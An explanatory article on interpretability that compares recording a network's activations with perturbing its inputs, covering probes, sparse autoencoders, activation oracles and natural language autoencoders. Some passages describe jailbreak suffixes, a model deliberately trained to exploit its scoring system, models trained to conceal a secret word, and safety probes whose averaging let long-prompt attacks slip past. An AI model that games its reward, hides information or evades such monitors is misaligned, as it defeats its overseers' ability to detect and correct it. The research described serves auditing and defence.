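# Passive and Active Study of Trained Neural Networks: Recording a Model's Signals Compared with Perturbing Its Inputs

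## What separates recording a model from perturbing its inputs?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. For example, it might turn the pixel values of a photograph into a probability for each of a thousand labels, or a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal constants, called weights, over many examples until the outputs are right often enough, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Usually the result is a system that works, but no one can say exactly how. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out.

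Much of the research on trained neural networks uses passive or active methods. Passive methods run the network on ordinary inputs and record what happens inside it. Active methods create inputs, or change existing ones, to see how the network responds. The two can give different accounts of the same network, even one small enough to work through by hand.

### A trained network is a fixed function

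Once training stops, the weights stay as they are, and what remains is a function in the ordinary mathematical sense. Most networks compute it in layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the input as $a^{(0)} = x$ and each layer's result as

$$a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\left(a^{(l-1)}\right), \qquad l = 1, \dots, L,$$

with the last of them, $a^{(L)}$, as the output $y$. Every $a^{(l)}$ is a list of numbers. One such number is an activation, and the thing inside the network that produces it is a unit. The most familiar unit is the neuron, a single entry in a layer's list. Typically it takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and passes it through a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, defined by $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which turns negative sums into zero.

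Besides single neurons, people often study channels in image networks and directions in language models. A channel is one detector applied at every position in the picture, and a direction is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. People study these because the features humans can recognise need not correspond to single neurons, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues explain in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024).

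A forward pass computes a network's output from its input, layer by layer, with no randomness. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) states this for a small example network, where a fixed input determines all the activations and the output. (A chatbot's replies vary because the surrounding software then samples at random from the probabilities the network computed.) So a recording can be exact, and recording does not disturb the network.

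The last basic concept is the gradient. For any number the network computes, whether an output or an internal activation, the gradient with respect to the input is the list of rates at which that number would change if each input number changed slightly. Training uses the same calculus but takes derivatives with respect to the weights.

### Listening to a cell, and finding what excites it

Physiologists met the difference between recording a cell's activity and searching for what drives it long before there were large neural networks to study. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Such cells fire even without a stimulus. *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) reports rates of roughly 0.1 to 10 impulses a second with no change in the light, and adds that many quieter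 cells "may have gone unnoticed". Recording alone would have given Hubel and Wiesel a cell's firing rate but hardly any clue about its function.

Hubel and Wiesel first showed the cats light and dark spots, which had worked well for cells in the retina, but cells in the cortex barely responded. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, describes one cell that did not respond for three or four hours, then responded vaguely, and then "went off like a machine gun" as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot into the apparatus. The cell was responding to the edge of the glass rather than the dot. The edge cast a faint straight shadow on the retina, and the cell fired for a dark line in one narrow range of orientations.

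The 1959 paper describes a more deliberate version of this. When small spots failed to map a cell, Hubel and Wiesel varied the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus until they got a clear response. One cell fired strongly to a vertical slit of light, 1° by 8°, but not at all to the same slit turned horizontal or to a round spot large enough to cover the cell's whole field. Out of several hundred cells, they studied forty-five thoroughly, for two to nine hours each.

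Neuroscientists call a pattern that drives a cell strongly its preferred stimulus. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces activation maximisation, a family of techniques that compute a preferred stimulus for a unit in a network, back to the cat experiments. In the slide story, varying the stimulus revealed what recording alone had not, but only after the experimenters accidentally showed the cat a pattern they had not thought to try.

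Even a complete recording of a network is not enough, although networks remove some of the difficulties that physiologists face. The note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists as the first advantage of studying networks that a researcher can get the responses of all neurons to as many stimuli as desired, and it describes recording every neuron over millions of natural inputs as common.

### Who chooses the input, and why

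Recording a model and perturbing its inputs differ in where the input comes from and what it is for. A forward pass is the same computation whether the input is a photograph from a dataset or a pattern an analyst invented, and the analyst reads the activations in the same way.

A passive method runs the model on unaltered natural inputs, meaning inputs like those in its training data or normal use, and only records the signals they produce. Reading the weights, which requires no input, also counts as passive. An active method constructs or alters inputs to see how the model responds.

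A method that only selects among natural inputs is still passive. An analyst who searches a dataset for the pictures that most strongly activate a unit is ranking existing inputs, and can't separate the features those pictures share. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates for a picture of a bird on a branch. The unit could be responding to the bird or to the branch, and if birds in the dataset mostly sit on branches, more pictures may not help much in determining which. An active method can paint out the branch. However, a bird on a blank patch may be an off-distribution input, one unlike anything the model trained on, and the unit's response to it may have little to do with how the model treats ordinary birds.

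### A network with three hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. They might come from two sensors on the same door. In the natural data the sensors always agree: half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The network has three hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5),$$

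$$y = 2h_1 + 10h_3.$$

An analyst who doesn't know these formulas, and who records every unit on every natural input, gets this:

| Natural input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Share of the data | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Recording more natural inputs would only repeat these two rows. In both, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each equal half of $y$, so they track the output equally well, and $h_3$ is zero.

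Suppose the analyst now tries to explain the output as a weighted sum of the units, $y = \alpha h_1 + \beta h_2 + \gamma h_3$. The first row doesn't constrain the weights because every value in it is zero. The second requires $\alpha + \beta = 2$ but leaves $\gamma$ unconstrained. The true weights (2, 0, 10) fit, but so do (0, 2, 0), which attributes the output entirely to $h_2$; (1, 1, 0), which splits it equally between $h_1$ and $h_2$; and (2, 0, −300). Joshi and colleagues call such a set an equivalence class, meaning a set of hypotheses that the available interactions with the model cannot distinguish.

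They connect the problem to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Its lowest rung covers questions of association, such as whether A correlates with B, and the next covers questions of intervention, such as whether changing A changes B. Evidence of association does not justify a claim about intervention. The table shows that $h_1$ and $h_2$ both correlate with $y$. The claim that only $h_1$ drives $y$ on these data is about intervention, and no quantity of natural recordings can establish it.

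On the invented input (0, 1), where only the second sensor is on, $h_2$ is 1 and the output is 0, so $h_2$ has no effect on the output by itself. On a second invented input, (1, 0), the output is 7. Here $h_1$ contributes 2, and $h_3$, which was inactive until now, has an activation of 0.5 and contributes 5. This is true of the function, but only when the sensors disagree, which never happens in the data. An analyst who started from (1, 1), switched off $x_2$ and saw the output jump from 2 to 7 could report that the second sensor strongly suppresses the output. That would be badly wrong as a description of what the network does with its natural inputs. Perturbation explanations can hardly avoid this difficulty, because the change that distinguishes two candidate causes may also activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

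Reading the weights would have settled the matter without any experiment. The weight from $h_2$ to $y$ is zero, and the formula for $h_3$ shows that it fires only when $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by more than a half. Learning that the sensors always agree, however, requires the data. Reading weights used to be a practical way to study networks. Mueller and colleagues recall that Rumelhart and co-workers, in the 1986 paper that popularised the backpropagation training algorithm, inspected each activation and weight of their network, and that later researchers sometimes pruned networks until they were small enough to read. This became impractical as models grew. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) counts 62 million parameters in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that is small by current standards. An analyst can print out any weight in a network of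 that size but seldom learns much from it.

### Borderline cases

Gradients are hard to classify as recording or perturbation. A gradient computed at a natural input requires no unnatural input, but it measures the response to an infinitely small change. At (1, 1) in the example, the derivative of $y$ is 2 with respect to $x_1$ and 0 with respect to $x_2$. These values distinguish the effects of the two sensors, which no recording could do. But the gradient doesn't detect the effect of $h_3$, because at (1, 1) the sum inside that unit is −0.5 and a tiny change leaves it below zero.

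Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, put gradient-based activation maps among the techniques that observe activations "without altering them". They also explain that such a map, for a network that classifies sounds, highlights the places in the input where small perturbations would change a layer's output most. Both descriptions are accurate. The method is passive because it leaves the input unchanged, but it answers an active question about what perturbing the input would do. Treating it as active seems the better guide to how far to trust it, since most of what can go wrong with a gradient can also go wrong with a small perturbation. The same holds for many attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output and often build on gradients.

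Linguists have long used minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single respect. Interpretability researchers run both sentences through a language model and compare the results. The comparison is passive if both sentences come unaltered from a corpus, and active if the analyst wrote or edited one of them for the comparison, even if the edited sentence looks ordinary. Joshi and colleagues list minimal pairs as interventions on the input, together with jailbreak suffixes, which are strings of text that people append to a request to get around a model's refusals. Active inputs can therefore look natural or very strange, and this difference is important.

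Pairs of inputs drawn from the data can't separate the effects of features that always change together. In the example, the only natural contrast is (0, 0) against (1, 1), which changes both sensors at once. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about text. They argue that nobody can test whether a model handles sentiment independently of topic without a case in which only one of them changes. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which requires a magnet because looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference.

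A third kind of method, usually called an internal intervention, overwrites an activation in the middle of a forward pass and leaves the input and weights unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) illustrates the most common form, activation patching, with two prompts. The analyst runs a language model on "Colosseum in Rome" and stores the activations, then runs it on "Eiffel Tower in Paris" with one of the stored activations pasted in. If the model's answer flips from Paris to Rome, the pasted activation mattered for the location. In the door-sensor network, forcing $h_2$ to zero on the input (1, 1) leaves the output at 2. Forcing $h_1$ to zero instead lowers the output to 0, even though both sensors still agree.

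It would be tempting to file this as one more way of perturbing, but internal interventions can reach states that inputs cannot. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, work this out for small changes. Adding $\varepsilon$ to the input shifts the activations at layer $l$ by

$$a_l(x + \varepsilon) - a_l(x) \approx J\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those activations with respect to the input. Whatever $\varepsilon$ the analyst picks, the shift has to be one that $J$ can produce, and in a real network such shifts typically make up a small part of what is conceivable.

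In the example, the three hidden activations are a point in three-dimensional space. The natural data occupy two points, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). All the inputs an analyst could construct, with both sensors anywhere between 0 and 1, produce points on a bent sheet. Overwriting activations can reach any point in the space, including (1, 1, 0.5), which no input can produce because $h_3$ reaches 0.5 only when the first sensor is fully on and the second fully off. Ren and colleagues present this longer reach as an advantage, and for some purposes it is. But it also means that an internal intervention can put the network into a state it could never have entered by itself, which is a different concern from strange inputs.

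### The same words with other meanings

Surveys often use "passive" and "active" for a different distinction. Zhang and colleagues call interpretation passive if it analyzes an already trained network, and active if it changes the architecture or training process to make the network easier to understand. By this definition, everything described above is passive, including the use of invented inputs. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) follows the same convention and explicitly classifies perturbation-based methods, which systematically modify the input, as passive.

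The terms "observational" and "interventional" are closer to this distinction, but authors disagree about whether changing an input counts as an intervention. Bereska and Gavves reserve "interventional" for approaches that perturb the model's components. They therefore classify feature visualisation, in which the analyst synthesises an input to excite a unit, as observational, alongside methods that only read recorded activations. It would be an intervention under Joshi and colleagues' definition, which includes changes to inputs, activations and weights. Mueller and colleagues also use "causal method" for changes to the model or to its inputs, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses "intervention" for both modifying input samples and zeroing neurons.

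Other authors use the two terms to distinguish evidence by what it is about. In *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, Conan (2025) uses observational techniques to find what information the network encodes and interventional ones to find which mechanisms it relies on. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) likewise separates information that an analyst can observe in the activations from information that the model causally uses. In the door-sensor network, $h_2$ is the clearest example of this difference, because an analyst can read the output from it perfectly on all the natural data, yet the network doesn't use it.

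## What can be learned from recorded signals alone?

Two rows were enough to record everything the door-sensor network does on its natural data, but each layer of a language model produces thousands of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Nobody can make sense of such a recording by looking at it, so passive methods are mostly ways to summarize it.

### Ranking inputs by a unit's activation

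The simplest method examines a single unit. The analyst runs the model over a dataset, stores the unit's activation on every input, sorts the inputs by activation and looks at the highest few dozen, called the unit's top-activating examples. The result is the analyst's written description of what these examples seem to have in common.

Doing this by hand is slow, and large models have millions of units. In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to look at examples for neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 and propose descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a cheaper version of this method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders, explained below, but the procedure is the same for neurons.

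Paulo and colleagues first recorded every unit's activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each unit, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked which tokens it responded to and how strongly, and asked a second language model what the passages shared. One unit was active on phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The second model described it as responding to "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often with the sense of a return. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million units.

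A plausible description can still be wrong, so it has to be tested on new text. Bills and colleagues asked a language model to predict the unit's activation at each token from the description alone, then scored the description by the correlation between predicted and true activations. Paulo and colleagues object that this method concentrates on passages where the unit is active, which make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a typical feature. A good description should also make it possible to predict when the unit is inactive. In their "detection" test, a language model gets the description and a mixture of passages, and has to identify which ones activate the unit. In "fuzzing", it gets passages with certain tokens marked, and has to judge whether those are the tokens that activate the unit.

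Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. If a unit responds to the word "bank" only in passages about rivers, but its description is just "the word bank", the description would do well at fuzzing because the marked token is "bank". It would do worse at detection because passages about money that contain the word would look like matches.

The choice of examples also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the top examples alone were concise and specific, but often missed the unit's weaker responses, which make up most of its activity. Sampling evenly from every level of activation could produce descriptions so broad that they meant little. Random sampling across the range covered more of the unit's activity, but sometimes captured the strongest examples less well.

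Researchers can't describe a unit from recordings in which it never responds. In one set of 131,000 autoencoder features for the language model Gemma 2 9B, 15% on average stayed inactive throughout 10 million tokens of text. When Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share fell to 1%. A unit that seems inactive may therefore respond to a kind of text the dataset lacks.

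Some units are also easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activated it had no simple description. They learned what the feature did by changing its activation during a run, which is an internal intervention. Recording had shown only that it was active before points where such words were likely.

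### Training a probe for one property

A linear probe works from the other end. The analyst starts with a property, such as whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack, collects inputs with and without it, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart using nothing but recorded activations. If $a$ is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

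The list $w$ has one weight per activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ (the sigmoid function) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $p$ is the estimated probability that the input has the property. With two activations $a = (0.8, 0.1)$, weights $w = (3, -2)$ and $b = -1$, the sum inside the sigmoid is 1.2 and $p$ is about 0.77.

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ but does not change the model itself. The usual loss is $-\ln p$ for an input that has the property and $-\ln(1 - p)$ for one that doesn't. In the example, the loss is 0.26 if the property is present and 1.46 if it is absent, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The finished probe gives one number per input, and its user has to choose the threshold above which that number counts as an alarm.

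Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this process for a deployed system in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. They used separate prompts for training, choosing the threshold and the final test. When choosing the threshold, they weighted a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. The final test included kinds of input that the probes had never trained on, such as very long prompts, of which the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

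A request of $n$ tokens produces $n$ lists of activations, and the simplest linear probe averages its score over all of them. This works badly for long prompts. If 100 tokens of an attack each score 10, and 899,900 tokens of harmless computer code each score −1, the average is about −0.999, compared with −1 for no attack. Kramár and colleagues instead used a probe that takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest. Their probe first passes the activations through a small nonlinear network, so it is not linear, but it uses the same recordings.

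| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The model whose activations the first two monitors use is the same in both rows. The information about the attack was in the recording all along, and the averaging lost it. A poor probe result is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks some piece of information. (A good one has problems of its own, since the model may make no use of what the probe finds, as with $h_2$ in the door-sensor network.)

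### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only what researchers chose to look for. Ranking examples doesn't require choosing in advance, but it works only when a unit's examples have something in common. Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. One explanation is that the model represents concepts as directions in activation space and has more of these directions than neurons.

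A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to recover the directions. It has an encoder, which turns a recorded list of activations $a$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder, which turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{a}$ of the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned. Each column of $W_d$ is one direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

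$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature cost something, with $\lambda$ setting the price. (Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the largest features.)

For example, suppose the dictionary for two neurons contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the recorded activations are (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct them perfectly from the first two directions, with strengths 0.6 and 0.8 and a penalty of 1.4λ, or from the third alone, with strength 1 and a penalty of λ. Training favours the second solution because its penalty is lower. If the model uses the third direction for a single concept, the autoencoder has found that direction even though neither neuron shows it by itself.

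In the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues worked with, fewer than 60 features are active at a time, so an analyst looking at one token gets a short list of features and their strengths. Training produces the features as numbered directions, which analysts must then label, again using top-activating examples and automated descriptions. Whatever the dictionary can't express is left in the reconstruction error.

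### Language models that describe activations

A sparse autoencoder can only describe an activation in terms of its own dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with methods that use ordinary English instead of a dictionary. These methods use a verbaliser, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and produce text about them. The activations are inserted only into the verbaliser, and the model under study runs undisturbed.

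Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers to answer questions. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. At each placeholder, after an early layer, the researchers add a recorded activation vector $v$ to the oracle's own activations $h$:

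$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The rescaling gives the inserted vector the same length as the activations already there, so vectors from different layers can go in without further adjustment.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the recorded model was following hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle was asked how that model behaved. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. The rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones, a task that needs no human labels. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

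The tests were designed to differ from the oracle's training. In one, other researchers had trained 20 copies of a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another, the hidden information was an encoded instruction in the prompt. The oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%, but prompting the model in the right way worked better than either. Prompts that try to draw out a secret are not ordinary inputs, so these tests combine an active choice of input with a passive reading of the result.

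An oracle could answer many questions correctly by reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering from that. To exclude this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then recorded activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, so the answers couldn't be in the text. Oracles for the open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training, and an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. Oracles can therefore recover some information that is in the model but not in the input, though not reliably.

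The AI company Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the method, also warns that an oracle's answer may be the oracle's own inference rather than the model's. A model might represent several facts about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and an oracle trained to guess demographics could combine those facts and answer "Irish". A linear probe is less able to do this because it can only add up activations.

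Better training questions help somewhat. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that the earlier question set encouraged guessing, because many answers couldn't be recovered from the activations supplied. They instead split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part, given activations from the first. Together with activations from more layers and other changes, this raised a chance-adjusted benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435. They call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. Asking the same question repeatedly also helped. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, but when at least eight of ten answers agreed, which happened for only 19.4% of the items, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time.

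All of this still requires someone to ask the right question. Natural language autoencoders don't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The verbaliser takes an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor gets only $z$ and has to produce the original vector. Both train to reduce the average of

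$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. This is the same idea as the sparse autoencoder, with English text in the middle where the feature strengths used to be.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Before this joint training, the researchers trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each recorded token. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage and 60–80% after the joint training. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

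This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. However, the descriptions often include false details about the input, so the researchers put more trust in general themes, and in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, than in any single statement.

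The most convincing results led to something the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, in one case before the prompt had reached the word "vodka". This suggested that the training data might contain prompts translated into English whose answers had been left in the original language, and the researchers found such prompts when they looked.

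Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a more controlled test on a model that the company had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI agent had to find the motive behind them without access to the training data. The agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them. A sparse autoencoder had supplied a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring system. The success rate is low, but the difference is what one would expect if a fixed dictionary of features lacks the concept that matters.

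Later work has made the method more practical. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) substantially raised the share of accurate claims by giving the verbaliser activations from many layers at once and adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly retrained copies of it. When they gave it the difference in activations between the original model and copies retrained to keep a word secret, it recovered most of the secret words.

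Bazzani and Mossing asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. Under almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The activations apparently hold information that the model doesn't report when asked, although the doubt about where the inference is made applies here too.

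Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and no change to the method improved the results much. The test depends on what the model would have done without the hint, and they suggest that activations may carry little information about such alternatives. An active method can remove the hint and run the model again.

### Rebuilding the input from a layer

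An analyst can find out how much of the input is left at a given layer by predicting the preceding tokens from an activation, as Activation Oracles do in training. For images and sound, the analyst can rebuild the input from its activations and look at it or listen to it.

In *Reading the Robot Mind*, Nussbaum (2023) rebuilt inputs from the layer outputs of a network that identifies East African birds by their calls. The network takes five seconds of sound as a spectrogram, which shows how loud each of 32 frequency bands is at each of 313 time steps. It has seven convolutional layers, each of which slides a set of small learned patterns, called filters, over its input and records how well they match at each position. To rebuild the spectrogram from one layer's outputs, Nussbaum multiplied each output by the filter that produced it, placed the result at the matching position and added everything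 up. Software can turn the rebuilt spectrogram back into sound for a bird expert to judge.

After the first two layers, the rebuilt picture was close to the original, and a listener could tell that it was a bird call. After the third, the picture was blurred and the sound was mostly noise. A max-pooling step between the second and third layers keeps only the largest value in each small block. A block containing 3, 9, 1 and 4 becomes a single 9, and the position of the 9 is lost. A similar blur appeared at the last convolutional layer, which also follows a pooling step. The network later reduces 159,744 values to 128, and Nussbaum could not get anything recognisable as a bird from these.

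Nussbaum concludes that the network discards much that an expert would use, and suggests pooling less. That may well be good advice, but the evidence for it is limited. The network classified 71% of its validation clips correctly from those same 128 values, so they must retain much of what distinguishes one species from another. The rebuilding formula also does not undo the pooling or the ReLU steps, and a better formula might recover more. So although a clear reconstruction proves that the information is present, a noisy one could be due to either the layer or the method.

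The door-sensor network is simple enough to separate the two. The hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ are copies of the two inputs, so the hidden layer loses no information. The output loses some, because $y$ is 2 for both (1, 1) and (1, 0.6), and no method could tell from $y$ alone which was the input.

### Recording a model in use

All these methods begin with the same forward passes, and a single pass produces the activations of every unit. Paulo and colleagues recorded 10 million tokens and got data on all the features at a layer, whereas finding the input that most activates a unit requires a separate search for each unit. The same recording can also be reused for a new probe or a question that arises later.

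A recording of ordinary use also contains inputs in their natural proportions, so it can show how often something happens. This matters for a monitor, because invented test cases can't show how many harmless users it will inconvenience.

Anthropic's current safeguard against requests to Claude for help with dangerous weapons uses a linear probe to screen every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier, which makes the final decision. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic says this system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for an earlier system that relied on separate classifiers. Google has also deployed probes based on work by Kramár and colleagues in public versions of Gemini.

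The probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to answer the user. Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model that checks the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a saving of about a millionfold for probes that matched medium-sized language models at spotting conversations that could lead to serious harm. In earlier experiments by Anthropic, a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

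Until recently, probes were used as a first stage that needed little compute, followed by a more accurate check. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that was more accurate than a language model that checked the text. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a running summary of the conversation from token to token, so each score reflects what came before. Training on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation taught it to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows. With the alarm set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model. It scores every token as the monitored model produces it, and with 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics processor, it reduced the model's output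 by 0.6%.

Verbalisers require far more computation than probes. A natural language autoencoder generates around 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An analyst therefore has to choose which moments to examine, and can use the readings of a probe that ran throughout the transcript to do so.

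## When do recorded signals mislead?

A recording of a forward pass is exact, so when a passive method misleads, the analyst has usually drawn the wrong conclusion from the recording. Researchers have documented several such mistakes, which need different remedies. For example, collecting more data doesn't help when a probe detects information that the model doesn't use.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

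A description based on top-activating examples depends on which inputs the analyst ranked. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how large this effect can be. The researchers ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 final-layer activations at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They then sorted the sentences by the activation of one neuron at a time.

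The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly followed a different pattern in each of three text sources. In the Quora data, they were questions about the meaning of a song. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. An analyst with only one of these sources could have written a confident description of the neuron that failed on the other two.

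To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues randomly picked 25 neurons. Two annotators noted any property shared by the sentences in each set of ten top sentences. They did the same for sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which sets were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but only 14% of the random ones, so most of the patterns were real. But the patterns also changed with the source, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

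The annotators also examined the top sentences for 33 random directions, each a combination of neurons with random weights. There is no particular reason to expect such a direction to represent a concept, yet both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these sets of sentences. So a consistent theme among a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the unit represents that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. Each source also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ from one source to the next. Differences between annotators also contributed, with one finding an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another finding 1.6.

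The door-sensor network shows the same problem on a small scale. The unit $h_3$ is inactive on all the natural data. If the second sensor broke and always reported 0, the natural inputs would become (0, 0) and (1, 0), and $h_3$ would be 0.5 whenever the first sensor was on. An analyst who began recording after the fault would call $h_3$ a detector for the first sensor, although its formula would not have changed.

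The obvious remedy is to test every interpretation on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. Some relationships between neurons and words do hold across datasets. They split the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word had a steady trend, meaning that it became consistently more or less common from group to group. Only 2 of the 5! = 120 possible orderings of five frequencies are steady, so a random ordering would be steady 1.7% of the time. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs had a steady trend. Only 1.9% had one in all four datasets, but chance would produce almost none.

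How the analyst combines the datasets also matters. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in one source with its ten highest in another, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one source outranked every top sentence from the other. If the sources were merged, the top ten would then all come from one source and again show a single tidy pattern, so it is safer to keep the sources separate. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues describe a related problem with evaluation in *Beyond Top Activations*. Studies that pay people to judge descriptions typically show them only the highest-activating inputs, which makes the results unreliable.

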